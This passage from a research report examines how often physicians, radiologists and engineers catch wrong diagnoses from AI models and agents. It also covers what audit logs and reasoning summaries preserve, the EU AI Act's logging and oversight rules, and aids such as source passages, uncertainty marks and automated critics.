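| Assistant right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) | 18 |
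| Assistant wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) | 16 |

Physicians who saw the suggestion were more likely to agree with it, by roughly the same amount whether it was right or wrong. ChatGPT's explanations had a similar effect on lay people answering factual questions. The evidence is weak, though. For wrong suggestions, the adjusted difference in agreement was 17 points, with a 95% interval from 3 points lower to 37 points higher. One of the paper's listed affiliations is the company that makes the assistant.

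In 40% of the consultations where the hidden suggestion was wrong, the physician independently made the same mistake. A presentation that misleads the model will often mislead the physician too, so a physician's agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if their errors were unrelated. Researchers also can't attribute every wrong diagnosis that a physician accepts to over-reliance.

Overall, physicians included the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 65% without it. Cusacovich and colleagues found the biggest gains on the hardest cases and a small loss on the easiest. That pattern, if real, would suggest showing the assistant's advice only when a physician is struggling. But they defined a hard case as one that physicians without the assistant got wrong, and each case had only about three such consultations. A case that looked hard by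 chance would seem to get easier with the assistant even if the assistant had no effect. Cusacovich and colleagues treat the finding as a hypothesis for a similar reason.

### Step-by-step explanations for radiologists

The best case for showing physicians a model's reasoning comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan, and asked for a diagnosis in free text. One group worked without GPT-4, and the other three saw its output as either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

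Radiologists given the step-by-step argument were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, 7.2 points more accurate than those given the plain diagnosis (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2), and 9.7 points more accurate than those given the list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

Their figures on how often radiologists followed the model suggest a different reason. Where the table gives a range, one number is for cases where GPT-4's explanation was correct and the other is for cases where it was not.

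| Format | GPT-4's diagnosis right | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 15 of 20 cases | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five (first choice) | 13 of 20 cases | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step argument | 16 of 20 cases | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the step-by-step argument as with the plain diagnosis. The group sizes imply that they followed 28 of 92 and 34 of 120, so both groups rejected about 70% of the wrong diagnoses. The step-by-step group did better because it followed more of the right diagnoses and had one more right diagnosis to follow. People who could see DeepSeek-R1's reasoning when they judged its exam answers showed the same pattern.

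The formats are hard to compare because GPT-4 made different mistakes in each. It was wrong on only four cases in the step-by-step format, and those errors may have been more tempting than the five in the plain format. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct, the step-by-step format still had an advantage over the plain one (p = 0.016). When they kept only cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage was no longer significant, and the group with the list had the highest accuracy. But this restriction also removed the cases where the choice of format mattered most, so neither check is conclusive.

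Radiologists shown the list of five did badly when its first choice was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options makes physicians less likely to think of anything that isn't on it. That can't fully explain the result, because the right diagnosis was on the list in 16 cases but came first in only 13. In the other three, a radiologist who took the first choice passed over the right answer lower on the list.

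Radiologists rated all three formats as about equally helpful, so their ratings would not have revealed the differences in accuracy. Physicians' ratings do reflect the quality of a model's reasoning to some extent. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 37 physicians scored and ranked analyses of nine clinical cases, some written by models and some by other physicians. Models with higher benchmark scores got higher ratings, but the ratings rose more slowly as the benchmark scores increased. The physicians judged the general quality of each analysis and never had to accept or reject a diagnosis, so the results don't show whether they would notice when a well-regarded model was wrong.

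### What engineers thought of an agent's diagnoses

*ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) describes an agent that diagnoses incidents in Kubernetes, a system for running software in containers across many machines. When an alert arrives, the agent (running Claude Sonnet 4.6) queries logs, metrics and the state of the system, then posts a summary in the team's chat channel. The summary gives a root cause, the evidence for it, recommended fixes and a confidence label.

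The researchers injected ten faults into a test system, and ARGUS named the right cause every time. They also interviewed six on-call engineers, who read a selection of the summaries. All six used the diagnosis to form their first hypothesis but questioned the recommended fixes. One said, "If it did not include recommended fixes, I would fully trust it."

The engineers reasonably trusted the diagnoses they read, since these were essentially right. For the same reason, the interviews can't show whether engineers would reject a wrong one. The interviews measured how engineers perceived the agent, which they may have judged more generously because it was developed inside their own organisation.

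One engineer described a real incident in which ARGUS correctly reported that the system could not download a container image but missed the underlying cause. A clean-up policy in the company's Amazon account, which ARGUS could not access, had deleted the image. The summary did not indicate that anything was missing, so an engineer who accepted it would have known the symptom but not what to fix.

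The scoring of the ten summaries comes closer to a test of detection. Two raters judged whether each summary named the specific fault, backed its claims with evidence and proposed usable fixes. A practising on-call engineer then reviewed the 30 scores and changed nine. Both raters had given full marks in four of those nine cases according to the paper's text, but five according to its results table. In one summary, the agent had suggested looking up an image in Amazon's registry when the image came from a different registry, Docker Hub. Another named the failing component but missed a reference to a settings file. The raters had a checklist and plenty of time, but they still passed errors that the engineer noticed. With one experienced reviewer and ten summaries, the evidence that expertise helps is mostly anecdotal.

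The confidence label would not have helped the engineers. Senja and colleagues didn't trust the model to rate its own confidence, so they calculated the label from the share of tool calls that succeeded and the number of other sources the agent used, such as records of past incidents. Under their rules, the two diagnoses that scored only "partially met" for correctness qualify for "Very High" confidence because every tool call succeeded. The three incidents with failed calls qualify only for "High", although their diagnoses were all fully correct. The label reflects how smoothly the agent collected evidence, but several engineers wanted to know whether the diagnosis was right.

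*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) studied an agent that worked on real incidents at Amazon Web Services. A runbook is a team's written instructions for handling known problems. The agent, running the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, read the runbook and the logs and commented on each new ticket with a likely cause and next steps. In the second phase, it also compared its first assessment with what the engineers had actually done and suggested edits to the runbook. Eight engineers handled 232 tickets this way. The paper's text describes two eight-week phases, but its tables cover eight weeks and then nine.

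D'Antonio and Xie measured how long tickets stayed open and how often engineers updated the runbook, but did not record whether the agent's diagnoses were right or how often engineers rejected them. They report that incidents were resolved faster, but their weekly figures only weakly support this. Tickets raised by automatic alarms stayed open for an average of 4.2 days in the first phase and 4.7 in the second, and the paper gives no figures from before the agent was deployed.

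The engineers did catch at least one mistake. The agent suggested adding a step to check a log file that didn't exist in that setting, and a reviewer discarded the suggestion. D'Antonio and Xie say that human review kept all incorrect information out of the runbook. They can't know this from the errors that reviewers caught, since any error the reviewers missed would have become part of the runbook. Such an error could also spread to later tickets, because the agent consults the runbook first when a new one arrives. D'Antonio and Xie similarly warn that an agent that can read mistakes in its own earlier comments will start to treat them as support for bad solutions.

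Neither study gives a detection rate for on-call engineers. The closest figure from software work comes from programmers who fixed 39% of the hidden defects in a coding agent's short Python programs, with no outage in progress. Researchers could fairly easily run a better test by injecting faults as Senja and colleagues did, replacing half of the summaries with plausible wrong ones, and recording what engineers do before they learn the truth.

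### Would engineers do better than physicians?

Without such a test, the physicians' results are the best available guide, but engineers could catch wrong diagnoses more or less often than physicians do because the two jobs differ.

Physicians can apply a great deal of general knowledge to each case because the same diseases occur everywhere, and the dermatology physicians answered most questions correctly without help. Much of what an engineer needs to know is local, as in the mlx5_1 case. The team in the runbook study probably had this knowledge because they had developed the service themselves, but a new colleague might not. The engineers interviewed about ARGUS estimated that it saved 20 to 30 minutes on an unfamiliar messaging system and two to five minutes on routine problems. The agent therefore helps engineers most on the systems where they are least able to tell whether it is wrong.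 In medicine, non-specialists and junior trainees are also more likely to agree with incorrect AI output, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

An outage also leaves less time to read. Four of the six engineers found ARGUS's summaries too dense to use during an active incident, and one realised in the interview that they habitually skipped to the summary section. ARGUS collapses the list of failed tool calls at the bottom of the message by default, so an engineer in a hurry is unlikely to see it. The dermatology study also gave physicians limited time, an estimated 20 to 30 minutes for 16 questions, or less than two minutes for each question and its cited passages. But they were under no pressure to restore a service, and they had to rate every citation before they could continue. A physician in a busy clinic might well skip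 that step.

The engineer's main advantage is that many diagnoses are easy to test. Someone who suspects `NCCL_IB_HCA` can change the setting and restart the job. If the job still fails, that is evidence against the diagnosis. Physicians can order tests too, but the studies mostly prevented them from doing so. Chanda and colleagues told participants not to consult other resources, and the simulated patients in the Spanish study refused requests for scans and laboratory work. The physicians' detection rates therefore reflect first judgements, made before the follow-up that might expose a mistake in practice. The review of medical education cites research in which people deferred to AI more as its output became harder to verify. This suggests that engineers will defer less when a test takes a minute and more when it means taking a service offline.

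For this reason, removing the recommended fixes from ARGUS might be a mistake, even though engineers distrusted them. The engineers said they would fully check a fix before running it, or at least question it, and checking a fix often reveals that the diagnosis behind it is wrong. A summary with only a diagnosis would give them less to test and, if the engineer quoted above is typical, less reason to test it.

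Engineers also tend to get feedback sooner than physicians. An alert usually clears soon after a successful repair, while a patient may recover despite a wrong diagnosis or see a different physician the next time. Quick feedback could make engineers better reviewers, since the programmers caught more hidden defects after seeing how their first solutions had done. However, a cleared alert shows only that the symptom has gone. An engineer who restored the deleted container image would see the service recover and could reasonably close the ticket, but the clean-up policy would still be in place. When it deleted the image again, a different engineer might be on call.

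## What do review logs keep, and what can an auditor establish from them?

That second engineer and an auditor who reviews the agent's work months later would both want to know why a colleague closed the first ticket. They depend on the review log, which is whatever the organisation kept of the trace and of the reviewer's decision. From a good log, an auditor can check what evidence the agent had, whether it quoted that evidence correctly and which sources it never checked, but can't learn why the model chose one cause over another. From December 2027, European law will require some AI systems to keep logs, but its logging rules don't mention reasoning text.

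### One entry from an invented incident

Suppose an online shop's checkout starts failing at 14:02. An agent investigates, and an on-call engineer accepts its diagnosis. A usable log entry might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 October 2026, 14:09:31 to 14:11:02 |
| Versions | The exact model, its settings, the agent's instructions, and the tools it could call (log search, metrics, release history) |
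| Prompt | "Checkout has been failing since 14:02. Find the root cause." |
| First tool call | Search the checkout log for errors, 14:00 to 14:09 |
| Raw result | 212 lines reading "timed out waiting for a database connection; 20 of 20 in use" |
| Second tool call | Fetch the database's processor load, 13:00 to 14:09 |
| Raw result | A peak of 71% at 13:20; between 38% and 44% from 13:30 onwards |
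| Reasoning summary | "The timeouts point to the database, and its load is high." |
| Conclusion | "The database is overloaded. Processor load reached 71% during the failures. Move it to a larger machine." |
| Reviewer's decision | Accepted at 14:13. Reason: "Same as last week." |

The auditor can check the agent's main piece of evidence against the raw result. The load did reach 71%, but that was 42 minutes before the first failure, and it never exceeded 44% while checkout was failing. Searching the tool results for "71%" would confirm the figure without revealing the mismatch in timing, so the log has to keep the times as well as the values.

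The auditor can also see that the agent never looked at the release history. If a new version of the checkout service had stopped returning connections after using them, all 20 would soon be in use, even if the database was idle. The auditor knows the agent could have checked the release history only because the entry lists the tools available to the agent.

The auditor can learn less about the engineer from the entry. It shows that the engineer accepted the diagnosis about two minutes after the agent finished and gave a reason without citing any evidence from this incident. The engineer may have been careless, or may have opened both tool results and misread them. To tell which, the auditor would need a record of what the engineer's screen displayed and what the engineer opened.

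The entry also doesn't prove that the diagnosis was wrong. The stated evidence doesn't support it, but a database can be overloaded in ways that processor load doesn't reveal. Nor can the auditor tell why the model settled on overload. The summary repeats the argument, and the experiments with planted hints showed that even the full reasoning text can leave out what swayed the model, such as a note about last week's incident. Someone has to run the agent again to learn what it would have concluded from the release history.

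### Logging the process around the decision

Some of the most useful fields in that entry have little to do with how the model reasons. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue that explanations of a model often leave out what an overseer needs, because many problems start outside the model. They want organisations to record the whole process around a decision, from the choice to buy a system to the effects of its decisions.

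The idea comes from English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. These bodies have no general duty to give reasons, and courts generally review how they made a decision rather than whether it was right. For instance, judges check whether the decision-maker considered all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant. An auditor can apply that test to the checkout diagnosis without understanding the model.

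Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into four stages and 12 steps. The last column of this table applies them to the invented case.

| Stage | Steps | Useful record in the checkout case |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Procurement, problem definition, impact assessment | Which kinds of incident the shop wanted the agent to handle |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | How often the agent was right in tests on database faults |
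| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | The entry above, the instructions to reviewers, and whether a larger machine stopped the failures |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Earlier audits and what the shop changed after them |

Cobbe and colleagues insist that records of the "use" step show what actually happens, because daily practice tends to drift from written procedure. The shop's rules may require engineers to open the evidence before accepting a diagnosis, but an auditor can't assume that they do.

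Cobbe and colleagues also warn against recording everything. Complete records take a great deal of storage, expose personal data and can overwhelm the auditor with detail. The researchers would prefer an organisation to work out who is likely to need an account of a decision, and record what that person could use. But somebody has to choose the fields before the incident, and Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete records can misdirect suspicion.

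The legal model has a weakness for diagnoses because an agent can check everything relevant and still name the wrong cause. A court can reasonably review only the process, but the shop needs to know when the diagnosis is wrong. The record of consequences therefore probably matters more for diagnoses than in administrative law. The framework is a proposal, and the paper doesn't test whether auditors who have such records reach better conclusions.

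Bi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *JustDiag!*, build a more structured record into root-cause analysis itself. Their system stores each piece of evidence with its source and its location in that source. It keeps a list of rival explanations, splits each one into claims, and has specialised agents judge whether the evidence supports a claim, contradicts it or is insufficient. It then ranks the explanations by

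score = support − contradiction, summed over the explanation's claims

An auditor could use this record, unlike the invented entry, to see why the system ranked overload above a connection leak. But the record explains the ranking only partly, because language models produce the verdicts that go into the score. The formula can also favour a diagnosis that comes with many easily supported claims. And if no agent proposes a connection leak, the record won't mention it.

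On 66 real incidents, the system scored 57.7 for its answers and 50.5 for its process, compared with 51.0 and 44.0 for a version without the structured record. It took about 45% longer. It also marked three cases as stalled, which an auditor may well prefer to a confident guess, while the other version marked none. The scores came from a judge that compared the output with reference accounts of the incidents, so they don't show whether a person would find more errors with the record.

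### Summaries in place of the reasoning text

An organisation that wants to log the model's full reasoning text often can't get it. OpenAI doesn't show customers the raw text and provides a summary only on request. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, customers receive only the final output by default but can turn on summaries. Anthropic's *Thinking* says that no setting returns the raw text, and that the newer Claude models omit the summary unless the customer asks for it. With default settings, a log of a current model from any of these companies will therefore contain no readable reasoning.

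Customers can get an encrypted copy of the reasoning from all three companies. They send it back with the next request so that the model can carry on from where it stopped, but neither they nor an auditor can read it.

Asking for reasoning summaries doesn't guarantee getting them. Google notes that a summary may be empty if the model reasoned only briefly. That seems likely for quick, familiar-looking diagnoses, which a reviewer has most reason to worry about. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a reply apparently from OpenAI staff said missing summaries were expected under certain conditions, particularly when the request includes tools, which diagnosing agents always use. The reply concerned o3, an older model, and mentioned improvements for GPT-5.

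A summary also comes from a different model than the one that did the reasoning, at least at Anthropic. If the summary of the checkout run doesn't mention releases, the auditor can't tell whether the agent never considered them or the summariser left them out. Anthropic's newer models can also write progress updates for the user between tool calls. With summaries turned on, these updates look the same as summarised reasoning, so an auditor could mistake them for the model's reasoning.

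Some developers provide the raw reasoning text. A March 2026 table in *When the Chain Breaks* lists DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral as returning it. The table also lists Anthropic's API as returning it for Claude Opus 4, which conflicts with Anthropic's current documentation.

The loss is smaller for an auditor than for a developer. An auditor can find both faults in the checkout diagnosis (the misdated peak and the unread release history) from the tool calls, the raw results and the conclusion. An organisation that can pay to store only part of each trace should probably prioritise the raw results.

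### Evidence that no longer exists

If the log keeps raw results, an auditor can still read monitoring data that has since been deleted, but only the data the agent fetched. In the checkout case, the decisive evidence might be a count of open connections before and after the latest release. The agent never fetched that count, so it isn't in the log. If the shop deletes detailed metrics after 30 days, an auditor in January can show that the October diagnosis was badly supported but may never learn what was wrong with the checkout.

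A log built from the agent's own queries leaves out any evidence the agent didn't query. This is a serious limitation because agents often skip relevant evidence.

One remedy is to save a fixed set of data for every incident, such as recent releases, settings and each service's main metrics, whether or not the agent requests them. This takes storage, and some of the data may be personal, so an organisation might do it only for serious incidents. The organisation also shouldn't rely on the model's developer to keep a copy of the trace. Customers can have OpenAI process requests without storing the responses, in which case their own log may be the only record.

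### Running the agent again

If the log can't show what the agent would have concluded from other data, an auditor can try rerunning the agent on that data. But the same model may give a different answer to the same prompt, because it normally picks each word partly at random. Developers used to reduce this variation by lowering a setting called temperature, but Anthropic's newer models reject any request that changes it from the default.

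The auditor therefore needs many reruns, which show what the model tends to do but not what happened on 14 October. Even if 20 reruns all blame an overloaded database, the chance of a different diagnosis on any one run could be as high as about 14%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. If 18 of 20 reruns blame overload without the release history and only 3 of 20 do with it, the auditor has good evidence that the missing query mattered.

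For a fair comparison, the agent needs October's data, so the auditor feeds it the logged results instead of letting it query the live system. This works until the agent makes a call it didn't make the first time. The log has no result for that call, so the auditor must either invent one or end the run.

OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict edits to an old run. If someone rewrites an earlier tool result, OpenAI removes the reasoning that came after it, from GPT-6.2 onwards. With Anthropic's latest models, the request can fail. An auditor can still change the load figure and generate new reasoning from that point, but can't change the evidence while keeping the later reasoning fixed. Outside auditors are limited further. Encrypted reasoning from some of Anthropic's latest models works only in the account that produced it or a linked one, and OpenAI removes reasoning that another organisation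 tries to reuse.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most direct legal rules on these logs, but the rules apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires such systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it operates once in use.

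*Record-keeping*, a practical guide to the Act, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. *Article 12* sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a database. Those logs must include the period of use, the database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The article doesn't mention prompts, tool results or reasoning text, though one could argue that reasoning text belongs in the log because it sometimes helps to identify a risk.

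Article 19, reproduced in DATUREX's *Art. 19 AI Act*, requires providers (companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name) to keep these logs for at least six months. *Record-Keeping*, a set of draft compliance notes from the company BAUER GROUP, gives the same minimum under Article 26(6) for deployers (organisations that use the system). The provider's duty covers logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". A company that builds a diagnostic product on another developer's model doesn't control the raw reasoning, so it could hardly keep that reasoning even if the Act counted it as part of the log. The duty covers what the AI system generates, but not the monitoring data of the system it diagnoses.

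Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes being able to notice anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output, and override it. The article sets no detection rate and doesn't require a provider to test whether overseers catch wrong outputs. A regulator might argue that "effectively" calls for some evidence, but a provider could offer training and a well-designed screen as that evidence. As the experiments on agent logs showed, a better screen can make people more confident without helping them catch more errors.

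None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

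| High-risk systems | Duties start |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment, education and access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into products that EU safety law regulates | 2 August 2028 |

The checkout agent would probably never be high-risk under the Act. The Act lists safety components of critical digital infrastructure as high-risk, but the European Union's amendment makes clear that a system meant only to improve performance or service efficiency isn't one. An agent that diagnoses patients is more likely to be high-risk, as part of a regulated medical device. Even then, the European Commission may limit some of the Act's requirements where product law provides equivalent protection.

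### Nobody seems to have tested the auditors

No published study appears to have given auditors logs of both right and wrong diagnoses by agents and counted how many of the wrong ones they caught. The closest evidence is the *AgentStepper* debugging experiment, but its participants knew the agent had failed and were looking for a software bug, not judging a diagnosis.

A direct test of which log fields help auditors wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could inject known faults, collect an agent's right and wrong diagnoses, and ask auditors to judge them a month later from the log alone. Some auditors would get complete entries, and others would get entries without the raw results, the list of available tools or the reasoning summary. Organisations could use the differences in detection and false-alarm rates to decide which fields to store, and regulators would have a better basis for setting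 the minimum contents that Article 12 mostly leaves open.

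## What helps reviewers more than reading the trace?

A reviewer who can't judge a diagnosis from the trace can still check it against something outside the trace, and the most useful aids make that check easy. In a 2026 experiment, people who saw passages from the source caught about 81% of wrong answers, while those who saw a model's explanation caught about 40%. For most other aids, researchers have measured trust, ratings or overall accuracy, but not how many errors people caught. Nobody seems to have measured how many of an agent's wrong diagnoses people catch with any of the aids below.

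### The cost of checking

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it helps the person verify the answer. In their main example, an AI says that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, the person has to solve the maze or trust the answer. If the AI also draws its path, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall, which is much quicker than finding a path. This check works whether or not the AI really found the path that way, so Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision. They don't extend the argument to debugging or audits.

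Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. Only three of the other 24 showed the same benefit, and in those three it also appeared when people saw just the AI's answer and its confidence. But Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were published, so the table illustrates their argument more than it tests it.

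Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested a similar idea on 731 people in five experiments. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze. The AI was usually wrong on one maze in five, and when it was wrong, its path went through a wall. Showing people the AI's path made them accept fewer wrong answers on large mazes (50 × 50 squares), but made no clear difference on small and medium ones. On a small maze, solving the puzzle takes little more effort than checking the path. In later experiments, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to check, and when a right answer earned them more money.

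A rough rule for an engineer follows from this. Ignoring false alarms, a check is worth making if

(1 − p) × d × L > c

where p is the share of diagnoses that are right, d is the chance that the check exposes a wrong one, L is the time lost by acting on a wrong one, and c is the time the check takes. Suppose one diagnosis in ten is wrong, a wrong one wastes five hours, and the check catches half of them. The check then saves 15 minutes on average. Looking up a setting for two minutes is worth it, but reading the trace for half an hour isn't.

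Checking would work less well in an incident than it did in the mazes, because every wrong path in the mazes had a visible flaw, whereas the quotations in a wrong diagnosis may all be accurate. Fok and Weld also point out that finding a path that goes through a wall doesn't prove the maze has no exit. Likewise, an engineer who finds that the evidence for a hardware fault is worthless has not ruled one out.

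### Passages from the source

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared three aids for checking facts that a model had extracted from articles about threatened animals. Each of the 162 participants judged 15 answers, such as where a study took place or what it found. The model's own answers were all correct, so the researchers had it write plausible wrong ones and used those for about 30% of the answers.

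One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the answer, and the third saw only a model's explanation. We can work out the rates in the first three columns from the accuracy and overall acceptance reported in the paper.

| What people could see | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | False trust | Time per correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
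| Full article | 74% | 9% | 11% | 46 s |
| Three paragraphs | 81% | 16% | 9% | 33 s |
| Model's explanation | 40% | 2% | 21% | 25 s |

Little of this was visible in overall accuracy, which was 86% with the article, 83% with the paragraphs and 81% with the explanation. The differences were not statistically significant. Most answers were right, so people who accepted nearly everything still scored well.

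The explanation was quick to read but gave people almost nothing to check, and they couldn't open the article. They also had some reason to defer to the explanation, because the instructions said that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. The researchers had actually told that AI to justify the answer, although it sometimes argued against a wrong one anyway. The experiment replaced the source with an explanation, which is a harsher test than giving people both.

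The paragraphs' advantage over the full article is less certain. People who saw the paragraphs rejected more answers, both correct and incorrect, perhaps because they doubted anything the three paragraphs didn't confirm. When an answer drew on several parts of the article, such as a list of threats to an animal, people were somewhat less accurate with the paragraphs than with the article, though this could be chance.

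Passages work best when the source states the answer. If the model's answer puts a study in Alberta and the paragraphs mention only Scotland, the reader needs no further knowledge to see the conflict. But a diagnosis is usually an inference from the source. In the mlx5_1 case, a search for passages matching "hardware failure of mlx5_1" would return the warning that the device couldn't be opened, which seems to support the wrong answer. A passage can be accurate and on the right subject without settling the question, as with the misleading citations in the dermatology study.

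In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tried to link evidence to conclusions more precisely. Their interface splits a model's answer and the source papers into individual claims and matches them. It shows which claims in the answer have support and lists relevant claims from the papers that the answer left out. For reviewing an agent's diagnosis, the list of omissions could be more valuable, since reading a trace rarely reveals what the agent ignored. But the list covers only documents that someone has already supplied.

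In the test, 26 NASA researchers and engineers each edited two model-written texts about Mars exploration, one with PaperTrail and one with an interface that had ordinary source links. They trusted the model less with PaperTrail (3.68 against 4.22 out of 7) but kept about as much of its wording (75% against 73%). Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that PaperTrail made people more cautious without changing how much they relied on the model.

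That conclusion depends on how much of the wording people kept, which is a crude measure. Someone who corrects the one false number in a 300-word text keeps nearly as much of it as someone who misses the error. The study didn't count the errors people fixed, so it can't show whether PaperTrail helped. It does suggest that the interface didn't make checking much easier or faster. People found PaperTrail harder to use than the source links, and the system took about 90 seconds to answer each new question in a task meant to last 20 minutes.

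### Marks that show where to look

A simpler aid leaves the text as it is and marks the parts that deserve attention. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested marks showing a model's uncertainty on 192 people without medical jobs. Each person answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, which got four of them wrong. Participants could follow the model's links or search the web.

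One group saw no marks, another saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, and a third saw the answer's uncertain words shaded in red. The last group saw a diagram of the reasoning with a score for each step. The table gives the paper's model estimates.

| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
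| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the marks improved accuracy, and the differences were not significant. But marks on reasoning steps led people to search the web less often, on 24.7% of questions compared with 34.2% without marks. People who saw these marks also followed fewer links and were less confident in their own answers than people who saw no marks.

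One participant in that group explained that the tool seemed to have summarised all the key information. Such marks are meant to show readers which steps to check, but people in this study seem to have used them as a substitute for checking. The marks also don't make a step easier to check. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately didn't select answers with good uncertainty scores, because current models are often overconfident when they are wrong. More accurate scores might have helped. Each group also saw a different kind of score in a different display, so the study can't separate the effect of the level of detail from that of the presentation.

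Flagging suspected errors gives a reader something more specific to check. *When the Chain Breaks* begins with a survey of nine experienced users, who looked for errors in a long reasoning text. Some judged the plan first, others went to the main assumptions and results, and some treated repetition as a sign that the model was struggling. Several lost track of which statement supported which when the model went back and corrected itself. The text also couldn't replace the web searches and prior knowledge that users relied on to check steps.

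ReasonDiag, the tool that came out of this survey, splits the text into sentences and picks out those that make a checkable claim. It looks up factual claims on the web. For logical steps, a language model translates the premises and conclusion into formulas, and a separate program tests whether the conclusion follows. The reader sees the suspect sentences in red, with lines to the later steps that depend on them, and can click a suspect sentence to see the evidence against it.

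On 13 labelled texts averaging 90 checkable sentences each, ReasonDiag found 80% of the false sentences, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were false. GPT-5 with a simple prompt found 66% of the false sentences, and 43% of its flags were right. If 10 of 90 sentences were false, ReasonDiag would flag about 26, including eight of the false ones. The reader could then check 26 sentences instead of 90, but this helps only if they keep taking the flags seriously after a run of false alarms.

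Sixteen people then used the tool on two reasoning texts that contained errors. They rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors and 6.00 for judging whether the reasoning was correct. The paper concludes that the tool helps compared with reading plain text, but nobody in the test read plain text, and the paper doesn't report how many errors people found. Ratings are weak evidence here, since people also gave high ratings to explanations that didn't help them catch errors. A tool that checks sentences also can't flag a log the agent never opened.

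### Models that look for the error

A developer who already knows that a run failed might leave the whole search for the cause to a program. *AgentTrace* (Wang, 2026) describes one that needs no language model. The program turns the log into a graph, linking each action to the earlier actions that supplied its data or messages. It then works backwards from the visible failure and ranks the earlier steps, mostly by their position.

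AgentTrace's top-ranked step was the actual cause in 94.9% of 550 artificial failures in multi-agent systems, compared with 68.5% for GPT-4. In one example, a coding agent typed a single equals sign where it needed two, and the program crashed two steps later. GPT-4 picked the crash as the cause, while AgentTrace picked the typing error.

These figures are weak evidence about real traces. The runs had only 8 to 15 steps, each with one planted error, and the procedure that generated them put 60% of the errors in step 2 or 3. AgentTrace got 87.3% right using only its position features, which ignore the content of the steps. Wang argues that early mistakes cause much of the trouble in deployed systems. That may be true, but the benchmark can't show how often it happens. On the much longer coding runs that Qi and colleagues collected, their own system found the decisive step only about a quarter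 of the time.

AgentTrace also needs a visible failure to start from. A wrong diagnosis often has none, because every tool call succeeds and the run ends with a confident conclusion. The method could therefore help a developer repair an agent, but it won't alert an on-call engineer to a wrong diagnosis.

A model critic, a second model that looks for faults in the first one's answer, could in principle help reviewers catch wrong diagnoses. It seems that no one has tested whether engineers catch more of them with a critic than alone. The closest evidence here is discouraging, since people who thought a second AI had checked an extracted fact rejected only 40% of the wrong ones. However, that AI was instructed to defend the answer, while a critic would be looking for faults in it.

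The form of the critic's output would matter as much as its accuracy. A verdict such as "This diagnosis is probably wrong" gives the engineer one more opinion to weigh. In the invented checkout incident, a more useful criticism would be "The load peaked 42 minutes before the first failure", which the engineer can confirm in seconds. A useful experiment would give engineers right and wrong diagnoses accompanied by a verdict, a checkable fact, or no criticism, and would include incidents where the critic is mistaken.

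### Answering before seeing the diagnosis

Organisations can also have reviewers write down their own diagnosis before they see the agent's. This stops the agent's diagnosis from shaping their first idea. It also makes checking easier for reviewers who have a good diagnosis of their own, because they can compare the two.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested measures of this kind, which make people think before they rely on an AI. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the measures made people accept fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. People performed best in the versions they liked and trusted least. These measures therefore require extra effort and lead reviewers to reject some good advice, and reviewers may resent the process enough to work around it.

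Answering first also doesn't guarantee that people will stick to a right answer. The physicians in the dermatology study answered first, but when the agent was wrong, they still gave up about a third of their right answers. The study had no group that saw the agent's answer first, so the physicians might have done even worse if they hadn't answered first.

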